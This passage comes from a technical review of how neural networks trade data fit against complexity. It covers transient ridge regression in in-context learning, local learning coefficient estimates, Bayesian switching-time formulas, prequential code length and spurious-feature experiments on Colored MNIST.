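The plateau is consistent with the prediction for intermediate T, since a constant LLC gap and a shrinking loss gap still delay the switch, but it undermines the prediction for high T. No network with T of 362 or more ended near dMMSE, so nobody could measure the LLC of dMMSE there. The claim that it is "much higher" extrapolates from a rising trend that had already stopped at T = 32. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether this explains why ridge persists at high T.

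### Why the comparison is only qualitative

Carroll and colleagues use the formula to predict the order of events but do not calculate when the switch should happen. A rough calculation shows that the formula would predict the wrong time if each training sequence counted as one example.

When T = 64, the first prediction in a sequence has no context, so ridge predicts zero and dMMSE uses the average of its 64 stored tasks, which has a squared length of about 8/64 = 0.125. This position alone contributes about 0.125/16 = 0.008 to the loss gap, and every other position adds more. Even if the LLC gap were as large as 240, the crossover would come by about 396,000 sequences, or fewer than 400 training steps. The real network was closest to ridge at step 9,200, after 9.4 million sequences, and had not yet moved to dMMSE. Measuring the loss in nats would widen the discrepancy, because it makes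 the loss gap larger.

The missing factor could have several sources. A gradient step extracts less from each example than a Bayesian update, as the slowed accumulation of evidence in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula also suggests. The lower-order terms of the free energy, which Carroll and colleagues assume cancel, could also penalize dMMSE further. The theory can therefore fit almost any switching time, and the match between the formula and the networks depends on the signs of the two gaps.

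Another difficulty is that the free energy formula needs both LLCs for the same training distribution, but Carroll and colleagues take ridge's LLC from the network with T = ∞, for which ridge is the optimal predictor. With 32 training tasks, ridge is not optimal, and its LLC may be different.

The networks also keep changing after they have adopted a strategy. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues estimate the LLC throughout training. For the smaller intermediate values of T, the estimate spikes around the step where the loss on new tasks is lowest, which fits a move from a simple solution to a complex one. For larger intermediate values, the spike is weak or absent. Later in training, the LLC declines for every T. An earlier study by Hoogland and others of the case T = ∞ found a similar decline while many of the weights in some parts of the network shrank to zero. The LLC of ridge at step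 150,000 may therefore differ from its LLC at step 3,000, when a network trained on 32 tasks was passing through that solution. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that an intermediate solution that they cannot isolate could govern the detour.

### How reliable the estimates are

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together with no nonlinear step between them. Theory gives exact learning coefficients for these networks, and the estimates agreed with them in models of up to 100 million parameters. No exact value is available for a standard image classifier, so the researchers compared only relative values there. They changed one training setting at a time and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum went with lower LLCs and better test accuracy. Carroll and colleagues follow this practice by keeping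 the architecture and sampler fixed. But changing T also changes the loss function, so their comparison is less clean than one between two learning rates.

Later work by Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), *From Global to Local*, is more cautious about the sampler. They point out that existing convergence proofs for SGLD assume the gradient of the loss does not grow too fast, and they prove that deep linear networks violate this assumption. They also note that the test by Lau and colleagues compared each estimate with the lowest LLC among all optimal solutions, which is only a lower bound on the true value at the point sampled. Hoogland also co-wrote the transient ridge study, so these doubts come partly from someone who uses the method.

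Hitchcock and Hoogland tested samplers on generated solutions whose exact LLC they knew. Plain SGLD, the sampler that Carroll and colleagues used, could be accurate on average, but only at step sizes where a significant fraction of its estimates diverged. It consistently underestimated the LLC of the most degenerate solutions but was accurate for less degenerate ones. If the same bias holds in transformers and the ridge network is more degenerate than the dMMSE network, the measured LLC gap between them is too large. A variant that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients was more robust and ranked solutions correctly over a wider range of step sizes. In a small language model, plain SGLD with too large a step returned plausible but wrong values with no obvious warning sign.

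The transient ridge study guards against some of this by requiring that the estimate not change with the step size. Its other checks gave mixed results. One standard test, which compares the start and end of each chain, indicated that most chains were far from convergence. Carroll and colleagues considered this test too sensitive and used the percentage difference instead, which was below 2% for 22 of the 25 checkpoints they examined. The chains looked least converged at the final checkpoints of the low-T runs. Those networks represent dMMSE, so the rising part of the LLC curve depends on the least reliable measurements.

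Other papers report similar practical problems. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) had to tune the sampler before its LLC estimates were numerically stable. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) adds that calibration can be resource-intensive when there is no known value to check against, as is usual.

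Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, raises a problem with LLC estimates that matters most for curves over training and much less for converged networks. The estimator subtracts the loss at w*, which makes sense only if w* is a minimum. On a slope, the sampler drifts downhill to lower losses. If the loss is exactly linear near w*, the estimate is negative, even though the surface has no curvature. Cai instead uses the variance of the loss over the parameter settings the sampler visits, multiplied by (nβ)². This equals the LLC under the same ideal conditions and needs no reference loss. Random batches inflate the variance, so Cai evaluates each setting several times and subtracts the noise. In five small image classifiers, the corrected measure fell and then rose again during training, while the uncorrected one kept falling. At one checkpoint,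 noise accounted for 77.5% of the uncorrected value. A slope still raises the corrected measure, so it too is a true LLC only at a settled solution.

A different objection comes from Turnbull and Simon's random-feature networks. Their squared error is convex in the trained weights, so it has either a single minimum or one connected flat set of equivalent minima, and ridge is just a region that the weights cross on the way there. A detour through ridge therefore does not require a gap in LLC between two solutions. Transformers may still have separate solutions of the kind that Carroll and colleagues describe, and the crossing at the onset of the detour suggests that they do, but transience alone is not evidence for them.

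## Predictions of when the simpler strategy is replaced

Several theories of training are consistent with a network temporarily using ridge regression, so that observation alone cannot decide between them. Timing is a better test, because a Bayesian account should predict how long the simpler strategy lasts and how that time changes with the number of tasks, T.

### The switching time in the fitted model

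In the model that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to transformer predictions, the log odds of memorizing after N training steps are γN^(1−α)ΔL(T) − κ(T). Here ΔL(T) is the loss gap, and κ(T) = ln 2·(K_M(T)^β − K_G^β) is the complexity gap after the exponent β has shrunk it. The switching time N* is the step at which the odds are even. Setting the expression to zero and solving for N gives

$$N^*(T)=\left[\frac{\kappa(T)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(T)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}} .$$

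At this step the network should be halfway between the two predictors, with a relative distance of 0.5.

The exponent 1/(1−α) strongly affects how the switching time depends on the loss gap. With α = 0, every step adds the same amount of evidence, so halving the loss gap doubles the switching time. With α = 1/2, the exponent is 2 and halving the gap quadruples the time, because the network needs twice as much evidence and evidence grows only with √N. With α = 3/4, halving the gap makes the switching time sixteen times as long.

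Adding tasks delays the switch in two ways. The memorizing predictor has to store more vectors, which widens the complexity gap, and its predictions become more like those of the generalizing predictor, which narrows the loss gap. The exponent magnifies the combined effect. The table below continues the earlier example, in which the generalizing predictor compresses to 4,000 bits and each stored task adds 250 bits, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.4. It assumes that the loss gap halves whenever T doubles.

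| T | Complexity gap κ (nats) | Loss gap (T = 64 is 1) | Switching time (T = 64 is 1) | Switching time with a constant loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 128 | 27 | 0.5 | 9.7 | 2.4 |
| 256 | 40 | 0.25 | 87 | 5.4 |

Each doubling of T makes the switch nine or ten times later. The assumption about the loss gap holds for the first prediction in a regression sequence, where the gap is proportional to 1/T. At later positions the gap falls more slowly as T grows, until T is large enough for many stored tasks to match the context, so the table probably overstates the delay at moderate T.

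The last column shows that a growing complexity gap may not be enough to make the switching time grow faster than linearly with T. Because β is below 1, κ grows more slowly than T in the long run. With a constant loss gap, each doubling of T would eventually multiply the switching time by only 1.7. If κ grows like T^β and the loss gap falls like T^(−δ), the switching time grows like T^((β+δ)/(1−α)), which is faster than linear only if α + β + δ is greater than 1. The superlinear growth that Wurgaft and colleagues predict therefore depends on the fitted values as well as on the trade-off.

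### How the free-energy crossover differs

The free-energy crossover is less sensitive to the loss gap. In the earlier example, with an LLC gap of 50 and a loss gap of 0.05, halving the loss gap raises the crossover from about 9,100 to 19,800 examples, a factor of 2.2 instead of 4.

Most of this difference comes from how the two formulas count training. The free-energy formula gives every example full weight, whereas the fitted model uses an effective sample size of γN^(1−α). If this effective sample size replaces n in the free-energy formula and α is 1/2, halving the loss gap multiplies the training needed before the switch by about 4.7, roughly the square of 2.2. Singular learning theory doesn't specify how to convert training steps into evidence, so it can't be used to decide between these two answers.

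The accounts also differ on how complexity changes with T. Compressed size keeps growing, but the local learning coefficient (LLC) estimates for memorizing networks levelled off above T = 32. If that plateau is real, beyond that point only the shrinking loss gap can delay the switch further.

Carroll and colleagues predicted only that the switch should come later when T, the number of training tasks, is larger. Results from their networks support this but don't establish how quickly the switching time grows with T. The step of lowest loss on new tasks marks the beginning of the departure from ridge, rather than its halfway point. Between T = 64 and T = 256, that step grows by a factor of 3.2 for four times as many tasks, which is slower than linear growth. Because the learning rate was still rising, one could instead measure training by the sum of the learning rates over steps, which gives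 a factor of about 10, faster than linear. The growth is also uneven, with the step of lowest loss jumping from 3,300 to 9,200 between T = 46 and T = 64.

### Tests on the urn task

Wurgaft and colleagues drew three predictions from their formula and tested them on the urn task, using eight types of ball, sequences of 128 balls and feed-forward layers of 256 units.

The formula implies that, for a fixed T, the relative distance should follow an S-shaped logistic curve when one plots it against N^(1−α). Wurgaft and colleagues took α from the fitted model and fitted the curve

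$$\frac{a}{1+e^{-b\,(N^{1-\alpha}-N_0)}}$$

to each training run, choosing a, b and N₀ separately every time. The curves fit closely. Even at high T they show a slow rise towards memorizing.

The fit is a weak test because a curve with three free parameters can match most smooth rises. The theory fixes all three parameters, requiring a = 1, b = γΔL(T) and bN₀ = κ(T), so b should shrink in proportion to the loss gap as T grows. Comparing the fitted values with these requirements would be a much stricter test. The requirement a = 1 already fails at a constant learning rate, where many of the fitted curves level off at other values.

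The formula also predicts that behaviour changes quickly near the boundary where the odds are even. Wurgaft and colleagues report that the second derivative of the relative distance, which measures how sharply the curve bends, is greatest in magnitude at the boundary. But they calculated it from fitted logistic curves, and the second derivative of any logistic curve is zero at the midpoint and greatest in magnitude on either side. In the example with a complexity gap of 17 nats and α = 0.5, these peaks lie about 15% before and after the switching time. Since the choice of curve guarantees peaks near the midpoint, the informative result is that the midpoints of the separate runs line up with the predicted boundary.

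The most demanding test is predicting the switching time. Few runs of 100,000 steps are long enough to include a switch at high T, so Wurgaft and colleagues trained for 2 million steps at T = 256 and 10 million at T = 512, lowering the learning rate in proportion to one over the square root of the training step. The observed times grow faster than linearly with T, as predicted, and most lie near the predicted curve. The last two depart from it because the networks moved towards memorizing more slowly than predicted. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that the benefit of lowering the learning rate wears off in long runs.

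There are two reasons for caution. The researchers chose this learning-rate schedule because it had made networks follow the theory more closely, so the test uses a training procedure that already favours the formula. The errors also appear at the largest T, where the formula matters most for deciding whether the simpler strategy is ever replaced. A stricter test would fix α, β and γ using only the runs of 100,000 steps and then predict the two longer ones.

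### Does the simpler strategy always lose?

Both theories imply that, at every finite T, the memorizing predictor eventually replaces the simpler one, though the switch can take an enormous amount of training. In the fitted model, the evidence term grows without limit as long as α is below 1, while the complexity gap stays fixed. In the free-energy formula, nΔL eventually exceeds Δλ ln n.

The regression experiments seem to contradict this. In the networks Carroll and colleagues trained, ridge persisted to the end of training at every T of 362 or more. They report that all their networks had converged except those with T = 182 and T = 256, whose loss was still falling very slowly.

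Raventós and colleagues put the threshold much higher than Carroll and colleagues do, partly because they measured something different. Carroll and colleagues define it as the T above which the network matches ridge at the end of training. Raventós and colleagues look for the T above which additional data stop pushing the network away from ridge, which is between 16,384 and 32,768 in their main network. A network trained on 362 tasks is above Carroll and colleagues' threshold but far below that of Raventós and colleagues. The architectures differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it implies that some of the networks that Carroll and colleagues classify as ridge would have moved away from it with more training.

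Wurgaft and colleagues argue that memorization continues to increase above the threshold. They cite the rising relative distance at T = 256 and 512, and the results at T = 64 in the same regression setting, where the distance to ridge shrinks and then grows. They think networks with more tasks would reach a similar turning point if training continued. The long urn runs are stronger evidence because the networks with 256 and 512 tasks did cross the halfway point.

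According to the critical steps that Carroll and colleagues list, the loss on new tasks was lowest between steps 28,300 and 39,900 for T between 362 and 724, long before training ended at step 150,000. For every T of 1,024 or more, including the network that never sees the same task twice, the lowest point came in the last 12,000 steps. Networks just above the threshold may therefore have begun to drift away from ridge. The loss curves are nearly flat, though, so the positions of their lowest points are weak evidence.

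### Why ridge might persist

Carroll and colleagues discuss four possible explanations and do not choose among them.

The networks may need more training steps. In the worked table the switching time grows roughly like T^3.2, so a fixed training budget would produce an apparent threshold. Ten times as many steps would only double that threshold, and four times as many would raise it by about 50%. Raventós and colleagues trained their small transformer four times as long and saw no change, but they could have missed a 50% shift because they had located the threshold only to within a factor of two. Carroll and colleagues object that, near their threshold, the lowest loss on new tasks does not occur close to the end of training. That rules out a simple delay in leaving ridge, but not a slow departure.

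**Limited capacity.** Memorizing can be favored only if the network's best approximation to dMMSE has a lower loss than ridge. This condition must fail for some sufficiently large T. It is harder to believe that it fails at T = 362, where the task vectors amount to only 2,896 numbers and the network has 2.65 million parameters. The network also needs capacity to compare the context with each vector. But if every stored task needed its own unit in the feed-forward layers, the threshold should be roughly proportional to the width of those layers. The smaller transformers of Carroll and colleagues, with layers a quarter or half as wide, had thresholds only slightly lower.

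Capacity also cannot explain why a network would match ridge regression exactly. The network could lower its training loss by predicting from the average of the training tasks when the context is empty, and storing that average takes only eight numbers.

A network may lose plasticity during training, so that later steps change it less than earlier ones. The threshold is roughly the T at which the turning point begins to overlap with a general decline in the LLC estimates. If many internal weights shrink to zero during this decline, further learning could become difficult. Carroll and colleagues call their support for this explanation preliminary.

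The fitted model can also represent a simpler strategy that is never replaced, although Wurgaft and colleagues don't use it for this. The effective sample size is a sum of terms A/n^α, which grows without limit only if α is at most 1. If the excess loss fell faster than 1/n, the sum would level off at a maximum. Ridge would then persist forever at every T for which this maximum multiplied by the loss gap is smaller than the complexity gap. Whether the simpler strategy is always replaced therefore depends on a power law holding far beyond any run that could be used to estimate it.

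Carroll and colleagues suggest that ridge may persist because of "non-Bayesian pre-training", meaning that the network fails to follow the posterior as the data accumulate. A region of high loss between the two solutions could keep the network from reaching dMMSE even when the posterior favors it. One could test this by starting a network close to dMMSE at T = 512 and training it on the same data. If it stayed there while a network with ordinary starting weights stayed at ridge, the starting point would matter more than the posterior odds.

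The evidence favours short training as the explanation at a few hundred tasks. The urn networks switched at T = 256 and 512 when trained for long enough, and no comparable result supports the other three explanations. No one has trained networks on thousands of tasks for long enough to tell which explanation applies there.

In a 2025 study of image labelling, Singh and colleagues used a small mathematical model of the two competing strategies to find a setting in which in-context learning emerges and then persists. The Bayesian accounts would predict this persistence if the competing strategy had no advantage in training loss there, so deciding whether the result is a counterexample requires knowing the loss gap.

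### Interventions that move the switch

An explanation earns more support from an intervention if it predicted the effect than if someone adjusted it afterwards.

**Network width.** When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the feed-forward layers, networks memorized at higher values of T. The direction is unsurprising, since a larger network should be able to implement a complex predictor more easily. But the formula has no term for width. The researchers refitted it at each width and found that β, which controls the complexity penalty, fell roughly exponentially as width increased. The settings they list include only three widths (32, 256 and 512 units), which are too few to distinguish an exponential from other declining curves.

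The switching time is very sensitive to β. In the worked example at T = 64, lowering β from 0.40 to 0.35 reduces the complexity gap from 17 to about 10 nats and cuts the switching time by more than a factor of three. A small change in β during refitting can therefore account for a large effect of width. Limited capacity would also explain why wider networks memorize more, so this result does not favour the Bayesian account over that alternative. Predicting the effect of width, rather than fitting it, would require a separate measurement of how width changes the complexity gap. The LLC could provide this measurement because it depends on the architecture. Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC for four sizes of transformer, but used the estimates only to compare the general pattern.

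Gradually lowering the learning rate, or *annealing*, brought some networks closer to full memorization. The log odds formula has no separate term for the learning rate, and on a simple reading annealing would delay the switch, because the network extracts less evidence per step. Wurgaft and colleagues present the effect as an idea that they then tested, but they drew it from an analogy with slow cooling, not from the trade-off between loss and complexity. The analogy also doesn't explain why the length of the warm-up period mattered.

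**Weight decay.** In Bayesian terms, a penalty on the squared size of the weights is a Gaussian prior that favours small weights. The prior counts only once, however many examples arrive, so it adds a fixed amount to the complexity gap and can only delay the switch. Ordinary weight decay is different because training applies it alongside the average loss at every step. The penalty then grows in proportion to the data, and the leading term of the log odds becomes

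$$n\left(\Delta L-\frac{c}{2}\,\Delta\lVert w\rVert^2\right),$$

where c is the strength of the decay and Δ‖w‖² is the squared size of the memorizing solution's weights minus that of the generalizing solution's. Suppose that c = 0.0001 and the difference is 400. The penalty is 0.02 nats per example, so once the loss gap falls below 0.02, the generalizing predictor wins however long training continues. Weight decay can therefore create a true threshold, and stronger decay should lower it.

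This agrees with the lower threshold that Raventós and colleagues found with weight decay, and with the lasting in-context learning in the first image-labelling study by Singh and colleagues. Both observations came before this explanation. The sign of the effect depends on which weights training penalizes. In a simplified model by Nguyen and Reddy (2024), which Carroll and colleagues describe, penalizing the circuit for in-context learning makes stored labels replace that strategy. Wurgaft and colleagues note that earlier researchers often used weight decay to make the switch happen within a practical training time. Compressed program size does not depend on the weights, so the fitted model cannot predict either effect. The free-energy account could, but only with measurements of both solutions' weights. Carroll and colleagues trained without weight decay, so it does not explain why ridge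 persisted at 362 tasks and above in their experiments.

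## Experiments that vary the amount of training data

The crossover formula depends on the number of training examples, but the experiments so far followed networks through training, where the number of steps, the learning rate and the network's history all change together. Each experiment needed an extra assumption to convert steps into evidence. Marty and colleagues avoid this by training a fresh network at each of many dataset sizes until its loss stops improving, then testing which features of the input it relies on. The n in nΔL − ΔK is then the size of the dataset. The drawback is that no single network adopts a strategy and later abandons it, so the design tests the trade-off but not the course of a training run.

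### Measuring complexity one example at a time

Predicting a crossover requires each strategy's complexity in nats. Marty and colleagues obtain it by *prequential coding*, which goes back to Philip Dawid (1984). *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) applied the method to deep networks.

Suppose that a sender and a receiver both have a set of images, and the sender has to transmit the labels. They agree beforehand on an untrained network and a training procedure. The sender encodes the first label using the untrained network's predictions. Both then train the network on that example, the sender encodes the second label with the updated network, and so on. The receiver can repeat every training step, so the sender never transmits any weights. The total is the *prequential code length*,

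$$L_{\text{preq}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\ln p_{i-1}(y_i\mid x_i),$$

where p_{i−1} is the network after training on the first i−1 examples.

At the end, the receiver has the labels and can also rebuild the final network p_n, so the message in some sense contains both. Subtracting the cost of the labels under the final network leaves the part that pays for the network:

$$K\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ln p_n(y_i\mid x_i)-\ln p_{i-1}(y_i\mid x_i)\big].$$

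This quantity is the area between the learning curve and its final level on a plot of loss against the number of examples. Suppose a network's loss is 0.69 nats per example until it learns to use a feature and 0.10 afterwards. The area is 59 nats if learning the feature takes 100 examples, and 1,180 nats if it takes 2,000.

Measured this way, large networks are much simpler than their parameter counts suggest. Listing the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, takes 166,000 bits. Storing a million weights at 32 bits each would take about 200 times as many. Blier and Ollivier encoded the labels in 45,300 bits, including the extra bits used while the network was still learning, with a network that reached 93% accuracy on test images.

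The exact calculation would require training a new network for every example. Marty and colleagues instead train networks only at exponentially growing dataset sizes and use each one to encode all the examples up to the next size. Even so, the computation required limited them to small images and networks with two hidden layers of 256 units.

### Digit, colour and watermark

Their task is a modified version of Colored MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits with misleading colours. The network has to decide whether a digit is 5 or higher. Each image contains up to three clues.

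The digit's shape is the robust clue because its relation to the label is the same wherever the images come from. The researchers can weaken that relation by flipping a fraction of the labels.

The colour depends on which of two *environments* the image comes from. In one, digits labelled 5 or higher are red and the others green. In the other, the colours are reversed. If three-quarters of the images come from one environment, a network can reach 75% accuracy from colour alone, but it will fail on a test set with a different mixture.

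The watermark is a random black-and-white pattern in the rightmost column of pixels, and each environment has its own bank of patterns. A network that has memorized both banks can tell which environment an image comes from. The colour then determines the label exactly, including flipped labels. This works only while the banks stay the same.

The researchers combined these clues into two scenarios. The table shows the lowest losses that a predictor using only those clues could reach, calculated from the noise settings.

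| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler strategy | Colour (0.56 nats) | Digit shape (0.42 nats) |
| More complex strategy | Digit shape (0 nats) | Watermark and colour (0 nats) |
| Settings | 75% of images from one environment, no flipped labels, no watermark | Equal environments, 15% of labels flipped, 50 patterns per bank |
| Effect of more data | Towards the robust strategy | Away from the robust strategy |

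Scenario A gives a minimum dataset size, below which the network relies on the colour shortcut. Scenario B gives a maximum, above which using the watermark shortens the total description. The robust strategy has the shortest total description between these two sizes. More data therefore helps up to this range and hurts beyond it, and Marty and colleagues point out that a limited dataset can protect a network from learning unreliable clues.

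The window of dataset sizes in which digit shape, the robust strategy, wins need not exist. Suppose one dataset contains all three clues, with three-quarters of the images from one environment and 15% of the labels flipped, and the strategies have complexities of 50 nats for colour, 650 for digit shape and 4,850 for the watermark. Digit shape overtakes colour at about 4,300 examples, and the watermark overtakes digit shape at about 9,900. If the watermark's complexity were only 1,000 nats, the network would switch directly from colour to the watermark at about 1,700 examples, and digit shape would never win. Marty and colleagues tested the two ends of the window on separate versions of the task, so their detailed comparisons do not show a network passing through all three strategies in order.

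### Predicted and observed switch points

To estimate the complexity and accuracy of each strategy, the researchers built a dataset for each clue in which they shuffled all the other clues, so that a network could learn only that one. They measured the area between the loss curve and the final loss on this dataset, and the loss on held-out images from the original task. To find the observed switch, they trained networks on the original task at each training-set size and shuffled one clue at a time in the test images. The drop in accuracy measures how much a network depends on the shuffled clue, and the switch occurs at the size where the drop for one clue overtakes the drop for the other.

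Across all the configurations, the correlation between predicted and observed switch points was 0.976. The points also lie close to the line where prediction equals observation. This is better evidence than the correlation, because a theory that always predicted a switch three times too late could also reach a correlation of 1. The predictions use no parameters fitted to the observed switches, whereas the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues has three.

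The switches also moved in the predicted directions. When colour was a less reliable guide to the label, networks stopped using it at smaller dataset sizes. When the researchers flipped more labels in scenario B, networks stopped using the digit earlier, because the flips raised the digit's loss but not the watermark's.

According to the paper's main text, a larger bank of watermarks delays the switch, but a figure caption has the switch coming earlier. The main text is right, because a larger bank makes the watermark strategy more complex and leaves both losses unchanged, so ΔK/ΔL increases and the crossover moves to a larger dataset. The figure supports this reading. Its points follow the line where predicted and observed switches are equal, so if the predicted switches come later with larger banks, the observed ones must too. The caption also has the switch coming earlier when a clue is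 made less predictive, which is correct, so someone probably repeated the wording by mistake.

The theory was less accurate about the shape of the switch, which was gradual instead of abrupt. Each of its candidate strategies uses a separate set of clues, so it leaves out strategies that combine them, even though combining them works better here. For example, a network that is still poor at reading digits might give an ambiguous one odds of 1.5 to 1 of being 5 or higher. In scenario A, a red digit is three times as likely to be 5 or higher as to be lower. Shape and colour are independent once the label is known, so the odds multiply to 4.5 to 1, or 82%. As the network gets better at reading digits, colour changes its answer less often. A Bayesian learner that could combine the clues would therefore also shift gradually, so the gradual switch counts against the two-candidate version of the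 theory more than against the accuracy-complexity trade-off.

### Whether "simple" means "quickly learned"

The main objection to this evidence is circularity. Marty and colleagues define a simple strategy as one that a network learns from few examples, then predict that networks trained on few examples will use the simple strategy. If the complexity measure is a learning curve, the theory may add nothing to the observation that networks learn some features faster than others.

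For an exact Bayesian learner the two descriptions are the same quantity. As Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, explain, the probability of a dataset is the product of the probabilities of each example given the earlier ones:

$$-\ln P(D)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\ln P(d_i\mid d_1,\dots,d_{i-1}).$$

The left side is the negative log evidence, and the right side is the learner's prequential code length, or the area under its learning curve. The evidence therefore cannot independently support an account based on learning speed, at least when the learner is Bayesian.

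However, speed in this sense means area, not time to convergence. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reports an objection by Lotfi and others that a model that converges in more steps can still have higher evidence if it starts with better predictions. For instance, an excess loss of 0.6 nats per example over 100 examples totals 60 nats, while 0.04 nats per example over 1,000 examples totals only 40.

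The prediction by Marty and colleagues also says more than "fast features first". They allow the network to stop learning a feature partway, so each feature offers many intermediate strategies with lower costs and higher losses. Let ℓ(m) be the held-out loss after learning the feature from m examples. Used on a dataset of size n, this partly trained strategy has the total description length

$$J(m)=\int_0^m\big[\ell(j)-\ell(m)\big]\,dj+n\,\ell(m).$$

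The derivative of J is (n − m)ℓ′(m). Since the loss falls with more examples, J is smallest at m = n, where it equals the whole area under the learning curve up to n. This assumes that the loss is the same on the shuffled dataset and the original task. The predicted switch then occurs at the dataset size where the areas under the two learning curves are equal.

On a simpler account, the network uses whichever feature currently gives the lower loss. Suppose that colour gives a loss of 0.56 nats from the start, while the digit's loss falls in a straight line from 0.69 to zero over 2,000 examples. The simpler account predicts a switch at about 380 examples, when the digit becomes the better predictor, but the areas under the two loss curves are not equal until about 750. Blier and Ollivier describe this delay as the *catch-up phenomenon*. One of their networks predicted CIFAR-10 labels better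 than chance after 1,000 examples, but its cumulative code length did not fall below that of guessing until after 5,000.

This makes the theory testable, because networks could have switched at the earlier point. The published agreement favours the equal-area prediction, but Marty and colleagues did not compare it with the simpler rule. Showing that the simpler rule does worse on the same networks would be valuable and take little work.

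The theory also predicts how the clues compete from curves measured separately, but the definition doesn't guarantee that a network trained on both clues will choose between them as if it were adding up the values from those separate curves. Lyle and colleagues offer a possible mechanism. They prove that when a linear combination of Bayesian models learns to predict the data, the model with the best estimated evidence gets the largest weight if the models' errors are independent. They also found that gradient descent gave larger weights to parts of an image classifier that predicted better during training. This supports the idea that features compete based on how well they predict during training, though this evidence also depends on learning curves.

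An independent complexity measure must not be derived from the learning curves it is meant to explain. It must be in nats, because a ranking of strategies gives the direction of a switch but not its timing. It must also take account of the network. In the calculation by Marty and colleagues, a strategy's complexity depends on the learning algorithm, and they suggest that pretraining lowers the complexity of robust features before fine-tuning begins.

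The complexity measure must also reflect what a learner can discover. Computers usually produce random patterns with a deterministic generator that starts from a short number, the seed. A short program containing the generator and the seed could reproduce an entire bank of watermarks, so Kolmogorov complexity would wrongly classify the bank as simple. A network has no practical way to find the seed and must learn the patterns themselves. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes the general point that the output of a secure generator is random to an observer with limited computing power.

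In the existing experiment, the size of the watermark bank comes closest to an independent measure of complexity. The researchers chose it before training, and changing it alters the complexity gap while leaving the loss gap fixed. The fitted-model studies lacked such an intervention. But bank size doesn't translate directly into nats. Two banks of 50 patterns with 32 pixels each contain 3,200 bits, while assigning each pattern to an environment takes only 100 bits, and the predicted switch would differ widely depending on which figure is used. One could calibrate the number of nats per pattern at a single bank size and then predict the switch at all the others without measuring more learning curves.

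### Does the excess loss measure the network's complexity?

Another weakness of prequential coding is that every bit of the message encodes a label, so it is not obvious that the prequential code length minus the final network's loss on the training labels is the length of anything. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) call this difference the *prequential regret* and prove that it is a length.

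Yang and colleagues consider keeping the inputs fixed and drawing the labels at random from their true distribution. Training on labels drawn this way would produce a probability distribution over the final parameters. They prove that, if training is deterministic, the expected regret is at least the average number of bits needed to specify the trained parameters under this distribution. If training has random elements, the expected regret is at least the information that the parameters carry about the labels.

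The theorem requires the final network to give the training labels at least as much probability as they have among all label sequences that would have led to the same parameters. Yang and colleagues cannot check this directly, but they expect it to hold for networks that fit their training data nearly perfectly, and to fail when a network underfits or when the labels can almost be recovered from its parameters.

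Even where the theorem holds, the regret is only an upper bound on a strategy's complexity, which limits its use for crossovers. If one strategy has a regret of 1,200 bits and another 700, the first could be anywhere from 1,200 bits more complex than the second to 700 bits less complex. The bound therefore does not justify treating the difference between two excess losses as the complexity gap. The successful predictions by Marty and colleagues suggest that this difference is often about right, but the theorem does not explain why.

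The choice of final loss also matters when labels are noisy. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) uses a similar quantity but, as Yang and colleagues describe it, subtracts the loss on a test set instead. Suppose that 15% of the labels are flipped and a network memorizes all of them. Its training loss is near zero and its test loss is at least 0.42 nats. On 10,000 examples, the regret then exceeds the test-based quantity by at least 4,200 nats, because only the regret includes the memorized noise as complexity. Marty and colleagues use the training examples in their basic derivation and held-out losses for the intermediate strategies. Early stopping should keep the two losses close, but the predicted switch in scenario B could depend on which one is used.

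Yang and colleagues compared the regret with the *generalization gap*, the difference between performance on test and training data. In 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.92 whether they measured the gap in loss or in classification error. An estimate of the information that the weights retain about the training set had correlations of only 0.25 with the loss gap and 0.08 with the error gap. The regret's correlations with the gap also exceeded 0.9 in 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes. Three of these 99 networks had negative regret, and all three were so underfitted that their training accuracy was below 25%.

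The regret correlates with the generalization gap partly by definition. The regret per example equals the generalization gap (final test loss minus final training loss) plus the average amount by which the loss on new examples during learning exceeds the final test loss. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the regret measures complexity, though the regret is still useful because it needs no test set.

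A more serious problem is that their formal guarantee about test error permits an error of 100%, whatever the regret. The guarantee concerns a pool of examples split at random into training and test sets, and its code has to specify which split occurred. Suppose a network is right on every training example and wrong on every test example. If its answers are fixed in advance, the probability that a random split separates the errors this way is one over the number of possible splits. The bound excludes only outcomes less likely than that, so it doesn't exclude this one. The same is true of the version for training with random elements. A better way of handling the split might fix the argument, but at present the support for a link between regret and generalization is empirical.

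### More data within a single input

Researchers can also vary the amount of data without changing a network's weights, by giving it a longer context. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, treat the context as a small dataset. A sequence model predicts each item from the earlier ones, so its summed prediction loss equals the prequential code length of the sequence. They conclude that training a network to predict the next item teaches it to weigh fit against complexity when it learns from a context.

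To test this, they trained two versions of the same transformer, which summarizes the context as a short vector that a small network uses to answer queries. They trained one version on new queries and the other on queries that repeated an example from the context, so the second version's training rewarded only fit to data already seen. The tasks were linear regression, sums of sine waves and the code-breaking game Mastermind.

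The two versions were equally accurate on new examples when contexts were long, but the first was more accurate when they were short, especially on harder tasks. In a related test, the researchers made the transformer output the coefficients of a polynomial. Given 15 noisy points, the version that had learned only to fit its context used high-degree terms to follow the noise, while the other stayed closer to the true curve.

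The pattern fits the trade-off, in which complexity matters most when data are scarce. But as in Deora and colleagues' Markov chain experiment, the training tasks alone could explain the simple answers, because a learner trained only on straight lines doesn't need higher powers.

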